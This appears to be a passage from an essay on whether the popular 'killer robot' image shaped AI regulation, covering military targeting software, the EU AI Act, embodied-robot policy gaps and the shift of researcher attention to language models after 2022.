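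These exemptions apply whether or not a system has a body, so they exclude an armed drone and a program that recommends bombing a building for the same reason. The AI Act was plainly written with software in mind, but it still doesn't regulate military targeting programs. If the image of robots from *The Terminator* had been what kept those programs unregulated, a law written with software in mind should have covered them.

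The interests of states and industry explain less well why killer robots came to public attention before other military software. A defence ministry can oppose a treaty, but it does not choose what Sharkey writes in the Guardian or which image an editor puts beside his article. Governments could also use the picture of rogue robots once it existed, as Israel did in 2017 when it called the weapons futuristic. If Bareis and Bächle are right that states and industry promote the view of autonomous weapons as machines with bodies, the picture and the interests worked together, and comparing dates will not separate their effects.

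### The turn to language models

After 2022, AI researchers' attention moved quickly from machines to language models. About eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues complained in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons had received "comparatively little attention of late". Researchers were more worried about cyber attacks, biological weapons, disinformation and the possibility of a rogue superintelligence.

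They thought this was a mistake, since the danger from autonomous weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Their main concern is that wars could become more common, even if the machines obey orders and each kills no more civilians than a soldier would. A country that can send machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so its leaders take less political risk in starting a war. Better software would make this problem worse, because it would make the machines a better substitute for troops.

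Researchers' concern about the weapons fell, relative to other worries, while the weapons were spreading and remained no less important to armed forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months, and Chinese and Russian plans to begin large-scale automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030.

Civilian robots have a similar problem. Perlo and colleagues, who found policy on embodied AI insufficient, reviewed existing policy in the United States, the EU and Britain. Self-driving cars are the best covered. A British law of 2024 makes a company legally responsible while a car drives itself. The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight. But a machine that can move from a shop to a private home does not fit rules for roads or airspace, and it is unclear which regulator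 should certify it.

There are also few tests of how safely robots with modern AI behave, but many for systems without bodies. EU laws even differ on how long a robot's "black box" data must be kept. Machinery law requires makers to keep data about safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months.

Article 22 is the oddest example. Perlo and colleagues think its drafters probably had virtual systems in mind, and they do not see how it would work with a fully autonomous robot. Someone refused a loan by a computer can write to the bank and ask for a human, but someone whose way is blocked by a security robot needs an answer immediately. Here the law fits software better than robots, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the delay claim.

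People who study a problem tend to think others neglect it, so these complaints deserve some skepticism. Perlo and colleagues also found a lack of rules on the physical harm that virtual agents might cause, so regulators had not simply switched from one subject to the other. Diplomats kept working on the weapons, too. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them in 2023, when newspapers were full of stories about chatbots.

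Researchers still changed focus quickly, and the fact that one popular product redirected much of their attention suggests that they were not very firmly attached to the robot picture. Perhaps killer robots had been prominent partly because, before 2022, few people had used AI that seemed capable of frightening them. Someone who thinks the picture had a strong influence could reply that it took a product as big as ChatGPT to draw attention away from robots, and that the fixation would otherwise have continued.

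The picture of rogue robots could have delayed European lawmakers' attention to general-purpose AI by two years at most. EU governments added general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act a year before ChatGPT's release and less than two years after GPT-3 went on sale. Even that upper limit assumes lawmakers should have noticed GPT-3 on the day it went on sale.

Military software is different because the mandate that governments gave the CCW talks in 2013 was about weapons, and it stayed in place after most people had stopped thinking of AI as a robot. If the robot picture influenced that mandate, it could have kept affecting the talks long after that.
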